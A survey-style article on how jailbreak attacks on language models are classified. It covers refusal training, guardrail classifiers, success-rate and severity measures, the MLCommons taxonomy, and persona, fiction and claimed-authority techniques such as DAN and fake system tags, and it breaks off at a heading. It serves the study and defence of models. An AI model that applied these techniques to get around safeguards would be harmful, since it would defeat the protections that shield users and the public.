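# Taxonomies of jailbreak strategies: how attacks on language models are classified, and how well the categories fit real attacks

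## Jailbreaks and the different ways of sorting them

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to get a model to provide what it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks have circulated since ChatGPT first appeared, and researchers have sorted them into taxonomies, which are sets of categories such as role-play, persuasion, encoding and gradual escalation.

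Published taxonomies of jailbreaks differ considerably, partly because they use different criteria. Some group prompts by what the text does, and others by the weakness in the model that lets the prompt work or by how the attacker obtained the prompt. A security team handling a new report mostly cares how much damage the jailbreak could do.

### Refusals and guardrails

Models learn to refuse requests late in their training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns language this way, but it also learns any toxic or dangerous material in the text. Developers may then train it on sample answers written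 by hired workers. In the next stage, preference learning, people score or rank several answers to the same request, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. These preferences are guided by the aims of making the model helpful, harmless and honest, and refusals come from the aim of harmlessness.

None of this deletes what the model learned in pre-training. A refusal is a learned tendency on top of that knowledge, and it is only as dependable as the examples used to train it. No set of examples can cover everything people might type.

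Developers therefore often add a guardrail, a separate filter or classifier that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. Anthropic uses safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, to catch dangerous uses in cybersecurity. The classifiers distinguish four kinds of request: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as writing exploits; lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and ordinary debugging. Anthropic included a "safety margin", so the classifiers block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Access controls and later monitoring add further layers. A jailbreak against such a system has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier, and a trick that works on one may not work on the other.

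Prompt injection is a related attack in which the hostile instructions reach the model inside material it is processing for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but may well be the victim in a prompt injection. Injected text can also use jailbreak techniques, and some security writers treat jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation) is different from both, though people sometimes call it a jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent it and publishes the system prompts itself.

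### Hazards, attacks and risk

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, classifies jailbreak attempts separately by hazard and by attack. The hazard is the kind of harm, such as hate or indiscriminate weapons, and the attack is the means of getting the model to produce it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call these two dimensions orthogonal because any attack can be combined with any hazard. They started with 264 undisguised harmful requests, called seed requests, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. They tested eight models on these requests, then transformed the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and tested the models again. MLCommons presents such results in a grid with hazards as rows and attack types as columns.

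A list that doesn't separate what an attacker asks for from how they ask can put the same prompt in two categories. If the list includes both "malware" and "role-play", a prompt that asks the model to play a hacker and write malware fits both, and nothing in the prompt determines which to choose.

Risk is a separate property, the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. Two role-play prompts may be identical except for the seed request, yet carry very different risks because one yields a rude limerick and the other a working exploit.

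Jailbreaks can be described at four levels, illustrated here by the best-known one, "Do Anything Now" (DAN). A prompt is the exact text that one user sent on one day. A template is the reusable wording, with a gap for the user's request. A technique is the idea behind the wording, in this case giving the model a persona, which other templates do in quite different words. A family is a top-level group of techniques, in this case role-play. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated domains, and gives DAN as an example. A collection of ten thousand prompts may contain a few hundred templates and a couple of dozen techniques, so a claim to have covered "thousands of jailbreaks" means little unless readers know which level was counted.

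### Counting successes

The most common measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw a response judged unsafe. If 30 of 200 prompts draw unsafe responses, the rate is 15%. The rate is easy to calculate, but it is harder to choose the prompts and judge which responses are unsafe.

Some requests would have succeeded without any attack. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe already, and the figure rose to 18.65% under attack. To isolate what the attacks added, they use the resilience gap:

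resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Here the difference is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points, which is much smaller than the raw success rate. This average covers wide variation between models. The three smaller models, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. That last result could come from real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised request, or a learned reaction to anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains, and a low success rate is consistent with all three.

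An attack's measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the responses. Maple and colleagues score each response on whether it legitimises the harm and whether it enables it. They use several language models as judges, calibrated against human ratings, and found that these judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. This error can change a success rate as much as a real difference between two techniques would.

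Attacks also differ in how many tries they take. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, on its test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but attackers can try again, and a 1.4% chance per attempt would grow to roughly even odds after fifty independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and a developer may notice and close the account.

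*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress. Its investigators kept trying until they got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first but complied in under twelve hours each, so the success rate would have been zero if only the first request had counted.

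For this reason some testers measure effort. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, that the institute had broken every frontier system it tested, so the systems could be compared by how long a jailbreak took but not by success rate. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours and those for other harmful content about ten minutes, and over six months the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort by how much money an attacker would need to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

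A model that refuses every request would score very well on all these measures but be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore counts refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones.

### What the prompt does, and why the model fails

Most taxonomies sort jailbreaks by what the prompt does, such as assigning a role, claiming authority, appealing to sympathy, putting the request into code or spreading it over several turns. These categories are practical because an annotator can usually identify them from the text, without knowing how the model was trained, and newcomers can understand the labels. Their weakness is that two prompts in the same category, such as role-play, may work for different reasons. A role-play prompt may also work for the same reason as a forged official letter, though the two look different.

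*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, instead sorts jailbreaks by cause, tracing them to two failures of safety training. In the first, competing objectives, the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. This can happen when a harmful request is disguised as an innocent educational question. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model can interpret a form of input that its safety training did not cover. The usual example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A model may have seen enough Base64 in pre-training to decode it, but the people who assembled the refusal examples wrote nearly all of them in ordinary sentences.

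Peláez-González and colleagues expand the pair, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, into four categories by treating training data as regions. The largest region is all the pre-training text. It contains two smaller regions, the answers that the preference data mark as helpful and those they mark as harmful, though each answer could in principle be scored from 0 to 1 on both qualities. These regions overlap because an answer can be both very useful to the person asking and harmful, and competing objectives arise in that overlap. Mismatched generalisation covers the pre-training text that the preference data never reached. The third category, "adversarial robustness", covers attacks that exploit a lack of robustness in parts of the harmful region with too few examples to produce a dependable refusal, where small changes to a prompt can get the model to answer. The fourth category,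 mixed attacks, covers any attack that combines at least two of the others.

Sorting jailbreaks by cause is appealing because a cause suggests a remedy. If the model has never seen refusals for some form of input, developers can collect examples. If helpfulness outweighs harmlessness, more refusal examples may do little, and developers have to change how training balances the two.

Sorting jailbreaks by cause has several problems. Peláez-González and colleagues present the two original failures as a leading hypothesis and concede that researchers do not understand well why safeguards fail. Competing objectives could be stretched to cover every successful jailbreak, since each ends with the model complying when it should have refused. Telling mismatched generalisation from lack of robustness requires knowing whether the training data contained no relevant examples or too few, and the developers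 of closed models seldom give outsiders access to that data. The cause also depends on the model as well as the prompt. The same coded request may expose a gap in one model and be refused by its successor, whose developers have filled the gap.

### Where the attack came from

A third way to sort jailbreaks is by how the attacker produced the prompt and what access that required. People write many jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. Others come from optimisation, in which a program generates candidate prompts, scores them by how close they bring the model to complying, and keeps the best. Optimised prompts can look like ordinary prose or gibberish, depending on the method.

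Attacks can also be sorted by the attacker's access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Peláez-González and colleagues, who mark the attacks in their scheme as black-box or white-box, point out that white-box attackers can also control more of the conversation. The provider of a closed model normally lets users write only their own messages, but someone running an open model on their own machine can also alter the system prompt and the model's words, including the beginning of its answer.

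The split between hand-written and optimised attacks does not match the split between black-box and white-box ones. The automated methods that Maple and colleagues list, including tree search and evolutionary optimisation, work through natural language, and several need only the model's replies. Some prompts also transfer, so an attacker can develop one on an open model with full access and then use it on a closed model without that access. The benchmark from Maple and colleagues is strictly black-box and tests only attacks that consist of a single text prompt.

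Sorting attacks by origin and access helps identify who could carry them out, but it describes the attacks themselves poorly because a person and a program can write the same prompt.

### How serious the result is

The newest way to sort jailbreaks is by severity, and it owes much to an episode in 2026, when US export controls briefly forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), when the company restored the model at the start of July, it said the incident had shown that there was no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. It was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s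 How to Fix It*, Gleave raises a separate complaint from outside testers, that laboratories listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them.

Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four judgements go into the level:

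- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that speeds up real experts scores highest. Output that only an expert could sift for the few correct answers scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
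- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the recipe to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the recipe. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

Adding up the scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or famous the jailbreak is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings, but they may not lower it. This rule partly answers Gleave's complaint, since a company cannot lower a finding's level after it has been scored. The company can still dispute the scores, most obviously the one for capability gain, which depends on what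 one thinks attackers could already do.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the finding would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

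A severity level therefore reflects conditions on the date it was assigned. It can fall as public tools improve, and it can rise overnight if someone posts the technique on a forum. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so it has no levels for jailbreaks that produce hate speech or advice on poisons. Interest in such ratings has nevertheless spread. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system that also includes scope and ease of deployment.

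### One prompt, four placements

Suppose a user successfully jailbreaks a model by asking it to play a story character who answers any question, giving that character a seed request about attacking a computer system, and asking for the reply in a simple code instead of plain English. The table shows which category this prompt falls into on each basis for sorting, and what could change that category.

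| Basis | Where the prompt goes | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt does | Role-play and encoding both; under a single-label rule, one of them | Removing the persona or the code |
| Why the model fails | Mixed attack: competing objectives (persona) with mismatched generalisation (code) | New safety training that covers coded replies |
| Origin and access | Hand-written, black-box | A program finding the same words by search |
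| Severity | Anywhere from CJS-0 upwards, depending on what the reply contains | Publication of the technique, or better public tools |

The entry for cause, "mixed", may be wrong. The label fits only if both the persona and the code contribute, which can be checked only by testing each without the other. If the persona succeeds alone, the attack doesn't need the code. Even if the code does matter, the reason may have nothing to do with the model's training. A guardrail that screens replies for dangerous content in plain English could miss the same content in code. That weakness would be in the filter, and neither Wei and colleagues' two failures nor the scheme that grew out of them covers it, because both describe the model.

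Each placement suits a different purpose. Benchmark designers need categories that two people will apply in the same way and totals that add up, so the taxonomy that MLCommons (2026) built for testing assigns every attack to exactly one category. For this prompt, that means recording either the persona or the code, but not both. A developer planning the next round of safety training would want to know about both, and would get only limited help from the label "mixed attack", which doesn't identify the techniques combined. Someone building an input filter cares about the surface of the text, so grouping prompts by a shared cause is little use if they look nothing alike.

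Sorting jailbreaks by severity helps the person on call, who has to decide whether a report that comes in at night can wait until morning. A technique label such as "role-play with encoded output" doesn't help with that decision. A training team can't use the severity level to choose which examples to collect, because two findings at CJS-3 may have no wording, technique or cause in common.

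## How the taxonomies were built

A technique label such as "role-play" is a researcher's summary of a particular set of material. Researchers have built taxonomies from prompts posted online, interviews with attackers, competition entries, chat logs and one another's papers. They have sorted this material by eye, by algorithm and by written rule. The choice of material matters as much as the sorting, because a technique that is missing from the material can't become a category.

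### Sorting prompts by hand

Yi Liu and colleagues made one of the first attempts in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023). They collected 78 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online, read them, and grouped them by what the wording did into ten patterns of three types. In "pretending", the attacker sets up a role or an imaginary situation. In "attention shifting", the attacker gives the model another task, such as translating or continuing a text, and the harmful request comes with it. In "privilege escalation", the attacker claims the model is running in a special mode with fewer restrictions.

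Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues sorted a larger set of 448 prompts for *Don't Listen To Me* (2024). They also found ten patterns, this time in five categories, but not the same ten as Liu and colleagues. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues cross-reference the two schemes in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), and their notes show one difference. Liu and colleagues have a single pattern for playing a character, while Yu and colleagues separate "defined personas" from "virtual AI", in which the model plays another AI system, and divide virtual AI into superior, opposite and alternate versions.

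Both groups made reasonable choices. Anyone sorting prompts has to decide how similar two of them must be to count as the same pattern, and the prompts alone don't determine the answer. Finer categories keep information that coarser ones lose, but each has fewer examples, and more prompts fall on the border between categories.

Sorting jailbreaks by hand takes few resources, and the categories stay close to the prompts' wording, so other people can usually recognise them. Its main weakness is that the categories depend on which jailbreaks were collected. People post the jailbreaks that worked for them and copy one another's, so a few popular templates can make up much of a collection. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that role-play templates and persona prompts tend to dominate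 informal collections, while less visible techniques that work quite differently are under-represented. Someone who sorts such a collection will distinguish finely among personas and may have one category, or none, for everything else.

### Asking the attackers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Nanna Inie and colleagues interviewed dozens of practitioners who write prompts to make language models fail. They analysed the interviews using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from what recurs in the data, without fixing them in advance. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

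0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* is based on this study. 0din is a bug-bounty programme that pays people who report flaws in AI models. The taxonomy groups techniques into strategies, and strategies into broader categories.

An interviewer can learn things that the finished prompt doesn't show, such as what the attacker was trying to do and which approaches they tried first and dropped. This helps when a prompt can be read in two ways. But attackers can be wrong about why an attack worked. Someone may credit flattery when the attack succeeded because of an odd format further down the prompt, and a second attacker might explain the same prompt differently. Categories that come from interviews can also be hard to apply when an annotator has only the text and can't ask the attacker about it.

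Some datasets combine the two kinds of evidence. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, the seven technique labels in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a 2024 dataset by Li and colleagues, drew on the attackers' notes about their reasoning. AnthropicRedTeam, a 2022 collection of attack transcripts by Ganguli and colleagues, also has tags for the techniques in each transcript, but outsiders can't access the tags.

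### Competition entries

Competitions produce far more material than forums or interviews. HackAPrompt, which Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023, drew about 600,000 adversarial prompts, and the organisers built a taxonomy from the techniques they found. All the entrants worked on the same set of tasks, so differences between entries reflect technique more than aim. The collection also includes failed attempts, which people seldom post on forums.

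HackAPrompt's rules, however, shaped what people submitted. In most rounds, entrants had to make a model output a set phrase despite instructions to do something else, which rewarded techniques for overriding a developer's instructions. Because the phrase was harmless, entrants had no reason to try techniques that make a dangerous request look innocent. A taxonomy built on these entries should therefore cover overrides better than disguises. Later schemes have borrowed from it in line with this. Giarrusso and colleagues cite HackAPrompt for prompts that hide a request behind a supposedly special instruction, and for very long prompts that push a model towards the limit of how much text it can take in.

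### Clustering and automatic mining

Researchers with thousands of prompts can use software for the first round of sorting. Shen and colleagues did this in *"Do Anything Now"* (2024) with 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They measured the similarity between prompts, linked similar ones into a network, and used an algorithm to find tightly connected groups, which they call communities. They found 131.

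These groups are closer to templates than to techniques, because they collect prompts that share most of their words and may separate prompts that use the same idea in different words. They are useful for studying how a jailbreak spreads and changes as people copy it, but someone still has to read the prompts in each group to learn what technique they use.

WildTeaming (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dependence on wording. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to describe the tactics in adversarial prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, then grouped the descriptions into about 5,700 distinct clusters. This figure isn't comparable with Shen and colleagues' 131, because the two projects clustered different things, and in both the number of clusters depends on how similar two items must be to count as the same. With automatic sorting, people choose that threshold instead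 of classifying each prompt, and this judgement is easier to overlook.

Other researchers sort published attack methods rather than individual prompts. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 17 representative attacks from the research literature and divided them into six categories by how an attacker makes them, for instance by hand or by optimisation. To compare the attacks under equal conditions, they ran them on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. A classification of only 17 attacks is easy to check, but it covers only attacks noticeable enough for somebody to write a paper about them.

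### Merging earlier schemes

By 2025 there were enough taxonomies for researchers to start combining them. Giarrusso and colleagues say their contribution is to consolidate techniques that others had studied separately, and that they introduce no new attacks. They matched categories that seemed to describe the same thing under different names, chose one name for each match, and recorded the cross-references. They then refined the combined taxonomy using attacks from a challenge they ran with students at Sapienza University of Rome.

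The scheme has three levels, with seven families at the top:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation
- persuasion
- cognitive overload and attention misalignment
- encoding and obfuscation
- goal-conflicting attacks
- data poisoning

The cross-references are useful because different schemes use so many names for the same idea. Impersonation and fictional scenarios, as Giarrusso and colleagues call them, are "cognitive hacking" in one earlier scheme, "pretending" in another and "virtualization" in a third. They also record partial matches. Their category for fictional framing corresponds to one of Yu and colleagues' patterns, "imagined scenario", but only partly overlaps with another, "joking pretext".

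Merging taxonomies also means leaving some of their content out. For the persuasion family, Giarrusso and colleagues started from Zeng and colleagues' list of forty persuasion techniques, grouped under thirteen strategies. They kept what they judged most relevant to jailbreaks and added observations from other work, ending up with six categories. One of the six, repeating an instruction until the model complies, came from a scheme by Rao and colleagues. Another team with the same sources could reasonably have kept eight categories or moved repetition out of persuasion.

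The greater risk is that categories with similar members may be defined by different criteria. Giarrusso and colleagues list comparable terms for encoding and obfuscation, including "orthographic techniques", "obfuscation" and "character-level encoding", which all describe something visible in the text. They also link this family to mismatched generalisation, which is a cause inside the model. New safety training can remove that cause without changing the text of the prompt.

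A merged taxonomy also lacks any technique that all its sources missed, unless new data adds it. Giarrusso and colleagues judge that none of the earlier taxonomies covers all the strategies seen in practice, and the new data here came from a single challenge.

### MLCommons sets the rules first

The first version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, came out in October 2025 and sorted attacks into fairly loose groups, such as role-playing scenarios, misdirection, encoding and cross-language attacks. Users could not tell from these labels which kinds of manipulation a model resisted, or whether a failure on one hazard would recur on others under a similar attack. If a model's score improved between releases, the model might have become more robust, or the mix of attacks might have changed.

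MLCommons therefore spent the next release, version 0.7 of February 2026, on the taxonomy alone. MLCommons stressed that it was not a benchmark release, and it ranked no models. Maple and colleagues wrote down what the categories had to do before they sorted any attacks. Their taxonomy is a tree. It divides at points called nodes and ends in leaves, which are the narrowest categories. They set six requirements:

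| Requirement | What it demands | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only scope | Include only single-turn prompts sent to a finished model | A test mixes jailbreaks with poisoned training data, and nobody can tell which caused a failure |
| Mechanism first | Divide the top level by how the prompt gets round safeguards, not by the harm | A label such as "policy evasion" lumps encoded requests with reworded ones and hides which defence failed |
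| One attack, one leaf | Give every prompt exactly one place | A prompt counts in several categories and inflates the coverage figures |
| One splitting rule per node | Use a single criterion wherever the tree divides | Different levels divide by intent, format and strategy, and new attacks have no clear place |
| Executable categories | Tie each category to prompts that testers can run | A category such as "indirect reasoning abuse" is too abstract to test |
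| Coverage of the major families | Span the main kinds of manipulation | The benchmark tests role-play and misses attacks behind many real failures |

Maple and colleagues then graded eight earlier frameworks against this list. The best met three of the six requirements, HackAPrompt met two, and the scheme by Peláez-González and colleagues met one. The MLCommons tree met all six, which is unsurprising because the same people wrote the requirements and built the tree to satisfy them. The grades measure how well each framework would serve this benchmark, and Maple and colleagues accept that the other frameworks had different purposes.

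At every level, the tree divides attacks by how the attacker alters a single prompt to make a model break its safety rules. "Mechanism" here means what the attacker does to the text, not what happens inside the model. The tree leaves out attacks over several turns, instructions hidden in retrieved documents, tampering with training, and multilingual attacks. Leaving out multilingual attacks fits poorly with the sixth requirement, because Maple and colleagues give translation as an example of the strategies a taxonomy should span. It also means the new tree has no category for the cross-language attacks that v0.5 tested.

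The team modelled its search for attacks on PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews that is common in medicine. They chose the databases and search terms in advance, removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and the preprint server arXiv for work in English that first became public between 2015 and 2025. They also included GitHub repositories and other curated lists, because several important jailbreaks had circulated among practitioners before anyone described them in a paper.

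The team collected reusable kinds of attack, such as templates or recurring tricks with characters, rather than single handcrafted prompts. They preferred sources that tested safety-trained models and gave figures for success. They excluded attacks that don't transfer to modern models, papers solely about defences, and attacks described in too little detail to classify unambiguously. A separate, faster route admits attacks that suddenly become prominent, when MLCommons' security group agrees that an attack has had substantial press coverage, spread rapidly among practitioners or attracted interest from a standards body. The team records these attacks separately from the main collection.

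The team drafted a tree with four families from the top down, drawing on existing taxonomies and practitioners' experience. They then placed each collected attack in the leaf that matched its main manipulation. They flagged an attack if it fit several leaves, fit none, or made a leaf so broad that it would hold almost anything.

When an attack was flagged, they first tightened the definitions. They split or merged categories only if that failed, and each such change needed an "axis sentence" stating the one cue that separates the branches. After every change, they reclassified the whole collection. They then checked the tree from the top for missing kinds of manipulation that were obvious and for two leaves covering the same kind, revised it, and returned to the attacks.

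If these repairs did not work for an attack, the team would state what was new about it, propose a branch, look for other attacks that used the same trick, and add the branch provisionally while they reclassified everything. Maple and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in. It alters neither the wording nor the encoding of the request, so it might justify a new top-level branch. The team would keep the branch only if it added explanatory power, and would otherwise remove it or merge it into an existing one. This keeps the tree from filling up with branches for one-off attacks, but it also makes the first example of a new technique the most likely to be placed under an old heading.

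**Stopping.** Maple and colleagues set five objective conditions for ending the work:

- No attack calls for a new top-level branch.
- No category needs splitting or merging to keep the boundaries clear.
- No two nodes describe the same manipulation.
- Every leaf and every major branch has at least one real attack.
- Every collected attack maps to exactly one leaf.

Three further conditions rest on judgement. The tree must be manageable in size and depth, practitioners must find its distinctions meaningful, and it must be complete enough for the current state of knowledge. The tree may not use catch-all categories to meet the conditions.

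**The result.** The finished tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves:

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the surface of the request and keeps its meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer text perturbations |
| Encoding Abuse | Puts the request into a code, special characters or a rigid format | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
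| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or take on a persona | Direct override patterns; role-play and templates |
| Composition & Ordering | Arranges or combines parts of the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

The finished tree has the same four families as the first draft. The team used the collected attacks to test whether those families were sufficient and to shape the levels below them, but not to derive the families themselves. A team that started from a different draft might have passed the same tests with different families. For example, persuasion has its own family in the scheme by Giarrusso and colleagues but doesn't appear in the name of any MLCommons family or category.

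MLCommons keeps the taxonomy in a public GitHub repository called jailbreak-taxonomy, as version 0.7.0. The October 2026 benchmark by Maple and colleagues uses it unchanged. The taxonomy also lists each mechanism's prevalence, meaning its share of the evidence the team collected. These figures reflect what researchers and practitioners have written about, so a technique that is easy to automate and publish could score high even if few attackers use it.

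One division in Maple and colleagues' tree breaks their rule that an attack's place should depend only on observable properties of the prompt. It separates plain from transfer perturbations by how the attacker produced the text. Plain perturbations are manual edits to one prompt, while transfer perturbations come from automated rewriting or sustained probing and are meant for reuse. Both categories have a leaf for paraphrases, so if a person and a program reword a request identically, the two texts go on different leaves, and an annotator who sees only the text can't tell which leaf is right. The problem is smaller for the other leaf under transfer perturbations, adversarial triggers, since some of these are strings of characters that no person would write.

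### Full coverage by construction

When the work stopped, every attack in the MLCommons collection had exactly one place in the tree. This result doesn't test the taxonomy, because the team would have kept revising it until that was true.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let E be the observation that every collected attack has a place when the work stops. If the categories are good enough to fit later attacks too, E is certain. If they are a patchwork that will fail on the next new attack, E is still certain, provided that the work stops at all:

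P(E | categories fit later attacks) = P(E | categories don't fit later attacks) = 1

The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so observing E should not change anyone's opinion about which kind of taxonomy this is.

Full coverage would be easy if each attack had its own leaf. It is harder with seventeen leaves, one criterion at each division and no catch-all. A badly chosen set of families might never have reached it, so the tree does summarize the collection.

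The team excluded the two kinds of attack most likely to be hard to classify. They dropped attacks whose descriptions were too thin to place unambiguously, and they set aside for future versions prompts that combine several techniques with no dominant one. Both decisions are sensible for a benchmark that needs clean labels, but they made it easier to find a place for every attack, because only attacks that were fairly easy to place were counted. The team's preference for rewording definitions over changing the tree had the same effect, since a definition can nearly always be broadened or narrowed enough to handle one awkward case.

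The same objection applies to anyone who sorts prompts by hand and stops once each has a label, which is a less formal version of what MLCommons did. Giarrusso and colleagues refined their scheme on the attacks from their own challenge and then used it to label those attacks, so a good fit there is also weak evidence that the scheme fits attacks from elsewhere. Clustering is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because an algorithm can leave an unusual prompt in a group of its own. Researchers can then report how many such leftovers there were, whereas MLCommons' rules eliminate them before anyone counts them.

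How well the tree covers later attacks can only be tested on those attacks. The obvious test is to freeze the tree, gather attacks that first appeared after the collection closed, and ask people who didn't help build the tree to place them. The residual is the share that fits no leaf. Even if every attack in a random sample of 200 new ones fit a leaf, the true residual could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The annotators would also have to agree on where each attack belongs, because a vaguely defined leaf could fit any attack.

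The MLCommons collection ends in 2025, so attacks from 2026 could be used to test whether the tree fits new attacks. The October benchmark doesn't test this. Maple and colleagues used the tree to select its twelve attacks, with at least one leaf from each of the eight categories, so the attacks were bound to fit. They left the tree unrevised, but that doesn't show that nothing new had appeared, since they didn't report looking for attacks that didn't fit. MLCommons says it will review the structure periodically as new strategies emerge.

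Shvets (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes unseen attacks in a taxonomy extracted from 932 security studies that appeared between 2023 and 2026. The taxonomy covers attacks on language models in general, not only jailbreaks. Published data fill 401 of its 507 leaves. The other 106 come from threat modelling, in which an analyst works out from a system's design what an attacker could do to it. The MLCommons rules would exclude these 106 leaves, because they require a real attack for every leaf.

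Shvets then arranged the attacks in a grid of four targets by six techniques and used it to audit public benchmarks. Three of the main ones, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, had no cells in common and covered at most a quarter of the grid. A grid like this can show gaps that a tree built only from known attacks would not, although a gap may simply be an attack that nobody finds worth making. The threat modelling that produced 106 of the leaves can at least be tested. It was a poor guide if new attacks keep appearing outside all 507 leaves, or if the 106 stay empty for years.

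## Role-play, fiction and claimed authority

The best-known jailbreaks leave the harmful request in plain words and change the context around it. An attacker can give the model a character to play, put the request inside a story, game or research project, or claim that the usual rules don't apply. People often call all three techniques role-play, and many prompts use all three at once. But each can be used alone, and they exploit different parts of a model's training.

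An attacker who wants advice on breaking into a house could use a persona, a fictional setting or claimed authority. A persona changes who answers: the attacker tells the model that it is a retired burglar and then asks the question. A setting changes what the answer is for, because the model stays itself but writes a scene in which a burglar teaches an apprentice. An attacker claiming authority tries to change which rules apply, either by saying that the developer has lifted the model's restrictions or by simply ordering the model to disregard them.

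*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives unusually explicit rules for classifying role-play, fiction and claimed authority. Its taxonomy covers prompt injection but includes techniques that began as jailbreaks, such as personas. The labels apply to short stretches of text, not whole prompts, so one prompt can carry several. Giving the model a persona or a fictional world is "scenario framing". An attacker who claims a role for themselves, such as the model's boss, is using "social engineering". If the attacker makes the same claim with a fake system tag, the label is "structural spoofing", because the text imitates a trusted format.

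### Personas

A persona can be a job title or a full biography with opinions and a way of speaking. Giarrusso and colleagues list the malicious expert, the criminal and the unfiltered AI as typical choices, and suggest that such roles work because the model associates them with unmoderated behaviour. The unfiltered AI is slightly odd because it can have everything the real model has except the refusals, while a criminal has a criminal's knowledge and motives.

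Persona attacks exploit two abilities that developers want models to have. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the voice of almost any character, and later training teaches it to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part. Damianakis and Psounis add that a model's safety behaviour is tied to the assistant role it learned in training. If so, giving the model a new role can weaken that behaviour even when the attacker doesn't mention the rules.

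A persona attack fails when the model refuses the request whichever character it is playing. Developers can aim for this with what Damianakis and Psounis call frame-invariant training, which teaches a model to treat a request the same way regardless of the frame around it. Developers can also limit which personas a model will adopt. A filter on the model's output is a separate defence, because instructions for a break-in are equally usable whichever character gives them.

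### Stories, games and research settings

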